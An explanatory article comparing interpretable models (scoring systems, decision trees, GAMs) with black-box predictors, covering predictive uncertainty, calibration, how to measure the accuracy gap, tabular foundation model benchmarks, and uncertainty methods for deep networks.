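# When auditability and uncertainty estimates justify a less accurate interpretable model

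## Black boxes, interpretable models and predictive uncertainty

A predictive model uses facts about a case to predict an unknown outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a patient will be alive in six months, or whether the police will arrest a released prisoner again. Hospitals, lenders and courts act on these predictions. Some methods produce a formula that a person can read from start to finish. Others, including deep neural networks, produce a *black box*, a computation so long and tangled that nobody can follow it from input to prediction. Choosing between them is difficult when the black box is a little more accurate but the readable model has other advantages, such as rules that an outsider can check and an indication of how far each prediction may be wrong.

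*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) compares an interpretable model with a more accurate one on kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which never reach a patient. The task was to predict whether someone on the waiting list would accept a given kidney within the first 100 offers. A single decision tree predicted correctly for 78.8% of the 21,574 test kidneys. XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many trees, predicted correctly for 81.5%, which is about 580 fewer mistakes. But the single tree places every kidney under exactly one written rule, and each rule comes with a range for the probability it assigns. Whether these benefits justify the extra mistakes depends on what people do with the rules and ranges, and on whether they could get the same benefits from XGBoost by other means.

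### What a person can read in a model

An *interpretable model* is one whose actual computation a person can read. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define it as a model that obeys constraints which make it easier to understand, and they doubt that one set of constraints could serve every field. For tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past strokes, the main constraint is usually that the model stays small. Three families of model are commonly used for such data. The example for all three is an imaginary 22-year-old man, just out of prison, with five earlier offences.

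A *scoring system* is a short list of points to add up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a person gets one point for being under 24 and one for having more than three earlier offences, and loses one for having none. The man scores 2. A conversion table then turns the total into a probability of a new arrest, say 12% for a score of −1, 27% for 0, 50% for 1 and 73% for 2. Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand. An algorithm can also write them, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes in a paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019 and that began to circulate a year earlier, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The algorithm searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

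average prediction loss + λ × (number of items on the list),

where the loss grows as the probabilities move away from what happened, and λ is the price of one more item.

A *decision tree* is a series of questions that ends in a prediction. Rudin gives a real example of the simplest form, a list of rules tried in order, which the CORELS algorithm found in court data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The 22-year-old man falls under the third rule. A defence lawyer with no training in statistics could object that the first rule predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man whatever his record. A penalty λ keeps this model short too. At λ = 0.01, a rule is kept only if it cuts the error on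 the training data by at least one percentage point.

A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, has one curve per input variable and adds up their heights:

log-odds of arrest = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(prior offences).

Again using invented numbers, suppose the constant is −0.5, the age curve is at +0.7 for a 22-year-old and the offence curve is at +0.9 for five priors. The sum, 1.1, converts to a probability of 75%. For a 50-year-old man with the same record, the age curve might be at −0.4, which lowers the probability to 50%. A GAM differs from ordinary logistic regression in allowing curves rather than only straight lines. Risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, and Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare for which a straight line in age would be right.

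A deep network starts from the same age and the same five offences. Its first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, repeating this many times with different weights. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. Anyone with access to the network can print every weight, but this does not help much, because after the first layer no number stands for age or for offences any more. The effect of five more years of age can depend on every other input at once, so no single curve can show it. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes such networks as storing relationships between variables in non-obvious ways. Large ensembles of trees have a similar problem, because each tree is readable by itself but the prediction combines all of them.

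Rudin also applies the term black box to formulas that a company keeps secret. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it, but publishing a deep network would not make it any easier to understand.

### Replacing a black box and imitating one

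A hospital that has a black box and wants something readable can fit a small tree in two ways. It can fit the tree to its patients' recorded outcomes and use it in place of the black box. Or it can fit the tree to the black box's outputs, to see roughly how the black box behaves, and keep using the black box for decisions. If f is the black box, g is the tree, xᵢ are the inputs of patient i and yᵢ is that patient's outcome, the first tree minimises the sum of Loss(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) and the second minimises the sum of Loss(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)). People often call either tree a *surrogate*, but in the strict sense only the second is one, and the first is an interpretable model. Murdoch and colleagues call the first approach model-based interpretability and the second post hoc interpretability.

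A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the black box. A surrogate with high fidelity can still differ from the black box in accuracy. If a black box gets a yes-or-no question right 85% of the time and a surrogate agrees with it in 90% of cases, the surrogate may be right anywhere from 75% to 95% of the time, depending on where they disagree. Rudin argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, so any surrogate that is needed must be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where.

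A surrogate can also match a model's outputs with a different calculation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in these data, so a linear surrogate can put weight on race even if the original formula never uses it. Rudin argues that examining the formula could settle whether COMPAS depends on race, but ProPublica's model could not. She does not claim to have shown that COMPAS ignores race.

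Some methods take their rules from a black box but their probabilities directly from outcomes. Pollack and colleagues also selected 80 rules from a random forest (an ensemble of trees, each grown on a different random portion of the data) and then looked up how often kidneys matching each rule had been accepted.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Predictive uncertainty* is a model's estimate of how far its prediction may be wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains its two sources by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary can settle the word's meaning, while nothing can settle the toss before the coin lands. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, as with the coin, remains however much data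 one collects with the same input variables. *Epistemic* uncertainty, as with the word, comes from limited data or doubt about which model to use. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on correcting both in classifiers, notes that a person who knew the true probability of every outcome for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty but all of the aleatoric uncertainty.

Measuring a new input variable can remove uncertainty that data from more patients with the same variables would not. For example, two groups of patients may overlap completely when a doctor knows only their age, but separate cleanly once she adds a blood test.

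Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. The first is uncertainty about whether the data have identified the best model of a given type, which shrinks as the data grow. The second is uncertainty about whether that type of model was right to begin with. A two-question tree has few quantities to estimate, so a modest data set can estimate them well, but if accurate prediction requires ten questions, the tree will make similar errors each time it is refitted to new data. Narrow error ranges on a very simple model are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem.

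More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, even though epistemic uncertainty is often defined as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where the outcomes are coin flips. In region 1, every outcome equals the same hidden bit. A million more observations from region 0 would leave the uncertainty about region 1 unchanged, while one observation from region 1 would remove it. A hospital that wants to use a model trained on adults to make predictions for children faces a similar problem. *Position* (2025) reviews the competing definitions of epistemic uncertainty and finds that they can conflict even in very simple cases. For example, a measure based on disagreement between models and one based on how many models remain plausible may rank the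 same situations differently.

Somebody who must decide immediately may treat a 50% risk the same way whatever the source of the uncertainty. The source matters when there is a third option, such as ordering another test, collecting more data or *deferral*, which means passing the case to a person or another model.

### Three statements about one case

A model can express its uncertainty as a probability, as an interval around that probability, or as an interval or set for the outcome itself. People often confuse these. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury. CRASH gives a hypothetical 54-year-old patient a 0.59 probability of death or severe disability within six months. This means that 59 of 100 patients with the same characteristics would be expected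 to have one of these outcomes, but the model can't identify which patients they will be.

The tool also prints a 95% interval of 0.477 to 0.693. This *confidence interval* reflects how much the estimate of 0.59 might have differed if the researchers had drawn another sample of patients. An interval from 0.081 to 0.891 around the same estimate would cast doubt on using it for that patient. Taking account of this uncertainty can also change the estimate. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives a risk of 0.051, but the average over all the plausible versions of the equation is 0.047, so he would no longer choose the biopsy.

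The third kind of statement is about what will happen. A *prediction set* lists the outcomes that the model cannot exclude at a chosen level. At a level of 90%, the set for the CRASH patient must contain both the good outcome and the bad one, since neither reaches 90% alone. More data would narrow the confidence interval toward a single value, but if that value were still 0.59, the set would still contain both outcomes. The contrast is clearer with quantities. A model might place the average hospital stay of similar patients between 6.1 and 6.9 days and still need a range of 1 to 19 days for the next patient's stay (invented numbers again).

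Even specialists can misinterpret confidence intervals. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* correctly explains that a risk of 11% means 11 in 100 similar people, but then says that another 100 might include 10 or 12 cases and that confidence intervals reflect this variation. Groups of 100 would typically vary between about 5 and 17 cases even if the risk were known to be exactly 11%. This aleatoric variation is separate from uncertainty about the risk itself, which a confidence interval describes.

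The confidence interval also omits uncertainty from modelling choices. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* examined how predicted heart risks in English primary care changed when modellers varied, among other things, their choice of variables or treatment of missing data. Predictions for individual patients changed considerably, but the usual population-level performance measures did not show this. By the study's extrapolation, the choice of model could cause 3.8 million patients in England to be misclassified as needing statins.

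Prediction sets come with a property of their own, *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate an average guarantee from a case-by-case one. With C(X) for the set and δ for the tolerated error rate, the average or *marginal* version is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the *conditional* version requires the same for (almost) every particular input x:

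P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − δ.

A model's overall coverage can be high even when its coverage of a subgroup is much lower. For example, a model that covers 93% of 900 adults and 63% of 100 children covers 90% of the patients overall.

### Ranking cases and getting the probabilities right

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases by risk. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability should turn out positive. A model can have one without the other, as in the example of ten invented predictions.

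| Case | Probability given | Did the event happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | yes |
| 2 | 93% | yes |
| 3 | 91% | yes |
| 4 | 90% | no |
| 5 | 88% | no |
| 6 | 86% | no |
| 7 | 84% | no |
| 8 | 82% | no |
| 9 | 80% | no |
| 10 | 78% | no |

The model ranks the positive case higher in all 21 pairs of one positive and one negative case, so its AUC is 1. But its predicted probabilities average 87%, while the event happened in 30% of the cases. A doctor who treats everyone above 50% will treat all ten patients, seven of them unnecessarily. Dividing every probability by three would preserve the order and lower the average to 29%, which is roughly how calibration corrections work. A model that gives everyone 30% has the opposite problem, because its average is exactly right but it doesn't distinguish between patients.

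A single mistake is weak evidence about a model's calibration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a photograph that an image network wrongly labelled "stone wall" with 88% certainty. If the network is well calibrated, about one in eight of the labels it assigns with 88% certainty should be wrong. The mistake is evidence against the network only if such errors are more common than that.

### The dispute over the trade-off

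Many people in machine learning assume that a readable model must predict worse. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, gave the belief its best-known form in a 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote, and he called the conflict the Occam dilemma. In Rudin's account of the exchange that followed, Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the American military, illustrated a call for proposals with a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

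Rudin's paper disputes this consensus, arguing that the idea that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She argues that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant on structured data with meaningful features, and says she had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Because surrogates are also unreliable, she concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. She explains why accurate interpretable models should exist using the *Rashomon set*, the collection of all models that fit a given data set about equally well. When the data are finite and noisy, this set tends to be large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. The argument shows only that such a model is likely to exist, and finding it can be computationally hard. The argument also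 depends on noise in the data, and Rudin's later essay accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language, where the input practically determines the answer.

Rudin calls the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but Murdoch and colleagues consider it common, because constraints shrink the range of available models and the best one may lie outside it. They disagree partly because they are considering different situations. Murdoch and colleagues are thinking of complex data, especially images, while Rudin is thinking of a whole project, in which people read the model, discover errors in the data and build a better version. When she worked on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the large gains came from repairing the data. But Rudin and colleagues concede that very small models nearly always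 lose some accuracy.

So the general claim can be right even if the kidney tree is 2.7 points behind. Rudin might well blame the method. The tree came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that picks one question at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole, and Pollack and colleagues did not report a tree from a modern optimiser. Rudin once considered a rule that would expose such omissions by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision to report how accurately interpretable models perform the same task.

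## How much accuracy an interpretable model loses

Rudin considered a rule that would require an organisation to publish two accuracy figures, one for its black box and one for an interpretable model. The *accuracy gap* is the difference in accuracy between the best model of each kind, and it is easy to mismeasure. A team that spends three months on a neural network and an afternoon on a decision tree will probably find a gap even if the task doesn't need a neural network.

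### Measuring the gap

Both models should use the same training cases and the same test cases. If a hospital plans to use the model on next year's patients, the test cases should be more recent than the training cases, because a random split would make the task easier than it will be in practice.

Both models also need equal *tuning*, which means trying different settings (such as the number of trees or the size of a penalty) and keeping whichever predicts best on a held-back part of the training data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for tabular data, tests every tunable model with its default settings and 200 random alternatives, allowing up to one hour per setting on each training split.

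Measuring the accuracy gap requires trying more than one interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For numerical outcomes, two methods led fairly consistently: symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves out of many small trees and usually adds a few terms for pairs of variables. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking was not stable and dataset characteristics did not help predict which method would do best, so a team with a classification problem should try several. It has to choose among them on the training data. Choosing the interpretable model that does best on the test cases would make the gap look too small, and choosing the black box that way would make it look too large.

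The people responsible should decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose before they see the results. Otherwise they may see a loss of 3.2 points and then set the limit at 3.5 to make it acceptable. Medical researchers also set a margin in advance when they test whether a safer or cheaper drug is "non-inferior" to the standard one.

Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and there are 2,000 test cases (invented numbers). Both models are right on 1,600 cases and both are wrong on 240. The black box alone is right on 100 and the interpretable model alone is right on 60, so their accuracies are 85% and 83%. With b = 100, c = 60 and n = 2,000,

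gap = (b − c) / n = 0.02,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.0063.

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.8 to 3.2 points. The whole interval is above zero, which is good evidence that the black box is more accurate. But the interval extends past the 3-point margin, so the test does not show that the loss is within that margin. If the proportions stayed the same, about 3,100 test cases would have been enough to show that it is.

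This interval is *paired*, meaning that it takes into account that both models faced the same cases. The 1,840 cases that both models got right or both got wrong add nothing to the difference. Someone who had only the two accuracies, as with the donor kidneys, would have to treat them as if they came from separate groups of cases. In this example, that would give a much wider interval, from −0.3 to 4.3 points.

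A similar method works for AUC and needs no formula. An analyst draws 2,000 cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the two models' AUCs on that draw. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Neither method accounts for how the models might differ if trained on other data, which is a reason to repeat the whole comparison on several splits.

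### Comparisons with ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) is the largest collection of evidence on GAMs. It reviews 143 papers, found by searching a database of peer-reviewed literature up to November 2024, that tried both a GAM and a neural network on the same real data. The papers cover 430 datasets. The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the GAM on 19%, and considered them equivalent on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were more interested in another model.

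Doohan and colleagues therefore compared the reported scores directly. For AUC they used

log [(1 − AUC of the GAM) / (1 − AUC of the network)],

which is zero for a tie and positive when the network is better. They found no consistent advantage for either side on this measure, or on the two most common measures for numerical outcomes. In older papers GAMs had higher AUCs on small datasets and networks had slightly higher AUCs on large ones, but both differences faded over time.

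The networks in these papers were mostly tiny. Where the papers gave enough detail to count, the median network had 21 parameters beyond its input layer. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven input variables. The results also varied heavily by paper. For AUC, 97% of the variation not explained by the studies' recorded characteristics was between papers, and only 3% was between datasets in the same paper. Differences in subject matter could explain some of this. But the same pattern would be expected if the winner depends on who did the tuning, and most papers did not describe their tuning well enough to check this. Finding no consistent winner is also weaker than showing that the loss is within a margin, as the example of the 2,000 cases illustrates.

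Having one team tune all the models avoids part of this problem. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven types of GAM and seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 runs to search for good settings. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This means that a readable model need not be less accurate, though it still could be on a particular dataset.

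INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 classification datasets by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp. They held interpretable models to a stricter standard of simplicity, typically a few rules or a small linear model. They could use such a model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets, but lost some accuracy on the remaining 30% or so.

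### Tabular foundation models

These studies provide little evidence about *tabular foundation models*, the black boxes that now lead on tabular data. Developers train these neural networks in advance, usually on a very large number of artificial tables generated from random cause-and-effect diagrams. A hospital can then supply its table of past patients and a new patient's data, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. The model described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has 220 million parameters. It would be even harder to follow than an ordinary network, because each prediction also depends on all the past patients in the table.

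TabArena makes it possible to compare such models with readable ones. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, each with between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They rate models with Elo, the system that chess players use. The expected share of datasets on which model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400)),

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

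Elo measures how often a model wins but not by how much. *Improvability* measures the size of the gap between a model and the best method. It is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is below the model's, averaged over all datasets, so lower is better. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on another foundation model, reproduces the full leaderboard of 99 entries as of October 2026. The table shows some of them, with the tuned and ensembled version of each model where there is one.

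| Model | Kind | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | tree ensemble | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | tree ensemble | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | tree ensemble | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | GAM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | tree ensemble | 1,173 | 22.7% |
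| Linear | linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% |

By the Elo formula, the EBM should lose to CatBoost on 70% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on 98%. The improvability figures give a rough estimate of how much the errors differ. If the best method on a typical dataset has an error of 1, the EBM's error is 1 / (1 − 0.206), or about 1.26, while CatBoost's is 1.20 and Kumo-Tabular's is 1.05. The EBM's error is therefore about 5% higher than CatBoost's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. On a task where the EBM has an AUC of 0.80, this would correspond to about 0.81 for CatBoost and 0.83 for Kumo-Tabular.

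These numbers don't refute Rudin's claim that a trade-off isn't *necessary*, because they are averages and don't show how models compare on any one dataset. But the claim is commonly read to mean that a good GAM will usually match the best black box on tabular data. At least on this benchmark, that was roughly true of tree ensembles but is not true of foundation models. Linear models were already well behind tree ensembles. TabArena also can't test Rudin's argument about repairing the data, because every model gets the same fixed datasets.

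The best EBM entry is slightly less readable than a single EBM because it is a weighted ensemble of EBMs with different settings. Averaging GAMs that predict a quantity gives another GAM, but averaging the probabilities from GAM classifiers generally does not, because their curves add up on the log-odds scale. Tuning without this final ensembling step gives a rating of 1,220 and an improvability of 21.2%, so the difference is small.

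Tuning has a larger effect on the comparison. With default settings, the EBM (1,192) and LightGBM (1,184) are practically tied, but tuning and ensembling add 63 points to the EBM and 227 to LightGBM. A team that tuned neither model would conclude that the interpretable one loses no accuracy, while a team that tuned only LightGBM would overestimate the loss.

TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split is appropriate. This excludes, for example, predicting outcomes at a hospital that contributed no training data. The newer BeyondArena benchmark includes such cases, as well as predictions for dates after the training data. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks did better than its model on these harder splits and on very large tables, although the lead disappeared when it excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows. In the BeyondArena results that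 Cheng and colleagues reproduce, the only readable models are linear, and their improvability is 29.0%, against 7.8% for the leader. It's therefore unclear how far behind an EBM would be at a new hospital, which may be what a buyer most needs to know.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist because the Rashomon set is often large. If L(f) is the expected loss of model f, f* is the best model available and ε is the tolerance, the set contains every f with

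L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

A short calculation shows why noise makes this set larger. If the more likely outcome in a case has a true probability of p, the best possible model predicts it and is right with probability p. A simpler model that predicts the opposite is right with probability 1 − p, so on average it makes 2p − 1 fewer correct predictions per such case.

Suppose the simpler model disagrees with the best one on a tenth of all yes-or-no predictions. If the best model is right in 60% of those cases, the simpler one is right in 40%, so its overall accuracy is 2 percentage points lower. If the best model is right in 99% of them, the gap is 9.8 points. When outcomes are noisy, models can disagree often and still have similar accuracy, so there are many ways for a simple model to be accurate enough.

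Crime and finance are noisy in this way. INSEAD Knowledge mentions that COMPAS predicted arrests no more accurately than a simple model using only age and criminal history. It also mentions that Morgan Stanley analysts found simple trading rules effective on very noisy financial data.

The argument is weaker when the input almost settles the outcome, because each disagreement then reduces accuracy a lot. It also fails when the simple models have the wrong form. Suppose patients have a bad reaction only if they take exactly one of two drugs, and half take each drug, independently of the other. On average, each drug makes no difference, so a GAM with one curve per drug will have two flat curves and give everybody a 50% risk. Adding a term for the pair solves the problem completely. But if the outcome depended in this way on ten drugs at once, no small tree or GAM would predict it well.

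One way to look for such combinations is to add up a black box's separate effects for each variable and see how much of its predictions the sum reproduces, although correlated variables can distort the result. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) uses this method to test explanations.

The measured accuracy gap can also depend on the amount of data. With 300 cases, a simple model and a complex one can appear equally accurate because the sample is too small to distinguish them. A difference may appear with 300,000 cases.

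The Rashomon set can shrink while the data stay the same, because it depends on the best model available. If the set includes models with up to 10% more error than the best, then based on the TabArena averages, the EBM is in the set when the best available model is CatBoost, but not when it is Kumo-Tabular. Some of what the tree ensembles failed to predict was evidently not noise. An organisation that relied on the Rashomon argument in 2024 to dismiss the accuracy gap would therefore need to measure it again.

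### Images, free text and open-ended language

The small gaps in the benchmarks all come from tables whose columns are each meaningful. A photograph can be written as a table with one column per pixel, but the brightness of a single pixel means very little by itself. A tumour can appear anywhere in the image, so a GAM with a curve for each pixel cannot represent one, and a small tree would use only a handful of pixels. The right answer is also often clear from the picture, so noise does not narrow the accuracy gap. INSEAD Knowledge lists facial recognition, diagnosis from medical images and the detection of illegal content among the tasks for which a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option.

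Free text suits simple models a little better. A scoring system that counts words can sort complaints by department quite well, because single words such as "refund" are very informative, but it will have trouble with a sentence like "I would not say the pain has gone". Scoring systems and GAMs cannot write text, so there is no accuracy gap to measure in open-ended tasks such as summarising a patient's file or answering the patient's questions about it.

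A GAM can still be hard to audit when images or text are converted into a short list of numbers. In one benchmark that Prior Labs uses, models that can't process images or text receive a neural network's output, compressed into 30 numbers. A GAM could fit a curve for each number, but nobody could tell whether the curves were reasonable because nobody would know what the numbers stand for.

### Narrowing the gap

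A *concept bottleneck model* uses a neural network to produce numbers that do have names. Suppose the task is to decide from photographs which skin lesions need a biopsy. Dermatologists first label the training photographs for concepts they already use, such as asymmetry, an irregular border and the number of colours. A network g learns to estimate these concepts from the photograph x, and a small readable model h then predicts from the concepts alone:

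prediction = h(g(x)).

A doctor can see that the model recommended a biopsy because it rated the border as irregular. If she looks at the lesion and disagrees, she can change that rating and see what the model predicts instead. The network can find concepts wherever they appear in the image, which a GAM on pixels cannot do.

The accuracy then depends on the list of concepts. If a lesion's texture matters but isn't on the list, h has no access to it, while an unrestricted network does. A missing concept is easy to add in principle, but experts have to label the photographs again for each new one.

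The step from pixels to concepts remains as opaque as before. The doctor can check whether the border is irregular, but not how the network decided that it was. The concept values may also contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. If developers train g and h together to predict the biopsy result, the network may learn to output 0.91 for irregular borders with a worrying texture and 0.97 for those without it. The second model can use this difference, but the doctor will read both values as "irregular". Forcing each concept to be either 0 or 1 leaves much less room for such hidden signals but usually reduces accuracy.

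A language model can do something similar for text without special training. A hospital that wants to predict readmissions could list questions about each discharge letter, such as whether the patient lives alone, whether she has missed doses and how many times she has fallen this year. The language model answers them, and the answers become columns in a GAM, next to age and blood pressure. The GAM then has a readable term for living alone, and staff can check a sample of the answers against the letters.

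Here, nobody can follow how the language model reads the letter. It may answer "lives alone" because that is written in the letter, or because it inferred it from the patient's age and address. Such inferences can be right often enough to pass an accuracy check while letting in information that the hospital meant to exclude. The answers can also change when the supplier updates the language model, which would alter the predictions even if every curve in the GAM stayed the same. If some of the letters were written after the readmission, the answers may reveal the outcome, making the accuracy gap look smaller in testing than it will be in use.

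For ordinary tabular data, a black box can help design a GAM that then makes predictions without it. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fit TabPFN to a dataset and use an explanation method to list the combinations of variables that matter for each case. They add the few most frequent combinations to an EBM as extra terms. On small regression datasets, an EBM with four such terms had an average rank of 2.26 among six models, behind TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.30.

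In TabArena, XGBoost is well ahead of the EBM on numerical outcomes, but Jia and colleagues used only datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten variables, where a simpler model loses less accuracy. Ranks also do not show how large the differences were. The advantage of this approach is that it does not use a black box to make predictions. Nobody can say exactly why TabPFN favoured one combination of variables over another, but the finished EBM learns readable terms from the recorded outcomes. Three-variable terms, which the method also allows, are much harder to plot than two-variable terms.

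## Estimating uncertainty in deep networks

One advantage of the kidney tree was the range around each of its probabilities. Deep networks do not produce such ranges by default, but researchers have been developing ways to add them since the early 1990s. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys most of these methods, which differ in how much computation they need and in the kinds of error they can reveal.

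### The softmax output

A network that sorts cases into classes ends with one number per class, the *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Logits of 12 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

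These probabilities require no extra computation, and they can be quite good on familiar cases. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that recent networks are often better calibrated than the older ones that made overconfidence a well-known problem. Good probabilities are harder to get on unfamiliar cases. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so the logits are made up of straight pieces. Far enough from the training data, the network is on its last straight piece, and the difference between the logits usually keeps growing with distance.

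Suppose a network was trained on patients aged 40 to 70, and the difference between its two logits is 0.1 × (age − 50). It gives a 60-year-old a probability of 73% and a 70-year-old 88%. If a clerk types 150 by mistake, the probability rises to 99.995%, so the network is most confident about an age no patient could have. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every logit by the same constant, only raises the age at which this overconfidence appears.

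Softmax also divides all the probability among the network's classes, so a network trained to distinguish two skin diseases will give at least one of them 50% or more even if the photograph shows a carpet. A softmax probability of 50% does not show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

### Averaging over many networks

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, so its Rashomon set is large. Rudin would search such a set for a simple model. A *Bayesian neural network* averages over the plausible settings instead. With w for the weights and D for the training data, its prediction is

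p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

The last factor, the *posterior*, is the probability of each setting of the weights given the data and a prior assumption about the weights. The plausible settings make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions can differ where there is none, and the spread is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so every practical method approximates it.

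*Variational inference* replaces each weight with a bell curve, which has a mean and a standard deviation. If q is the collection of bell curves, training minimises

−E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w)).

The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data. The second measures how far q is from the prior, and it keeps the bell curves from shrinking to single points. To make a prediction, the network draws many sets of weights from q and averages the resulting predictions. This method doubles the number of quantities to learn and slows training and prediction. It also tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, because the bell curves settle around one solution, while a large network has many, separated by weights that fit badly. Markov chain Monte Carlo is more faithful because it draws samples whose distribution approaches the true posterior, but it requires too much computation for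 most uses.

The *Laplace approximation* works on a network that somebody has already trained. It measures how sharply the total loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If a small change makes the fit much worse, the data determine that weight precisely. For a single weight,

standard deviation = 1 / √(curvature of the loss),

so a curvature of 400 gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. For a million weights, the curvatures form a table with a trillion entries, since every pair of weights has one, and users have to simplify it. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used only the last layer for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the larger ImageNet collection, limited resources led to a further simplification, which ignored all the entries for pairs of different weights.

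A last-layer approximation already helps with the 150-year-old. Suppose the last layer multiplies (age − 50) by a weight of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If m is the mean of the logit difference and v is its variance, the average probability is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8))).

At age 70, m is 2 and v is 1, which lowers the probability from 88% to 84%. At 150, m is 10 and v is 25, and the probability falls from 99.995% to 95%, which is still high for an age that is a typing error. The probability stays below 97% at any age because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. The last-layer version also ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers. If they turn an unfamiliar X-ray into the same features as a familiar one, both get the same uncertainty estimate.

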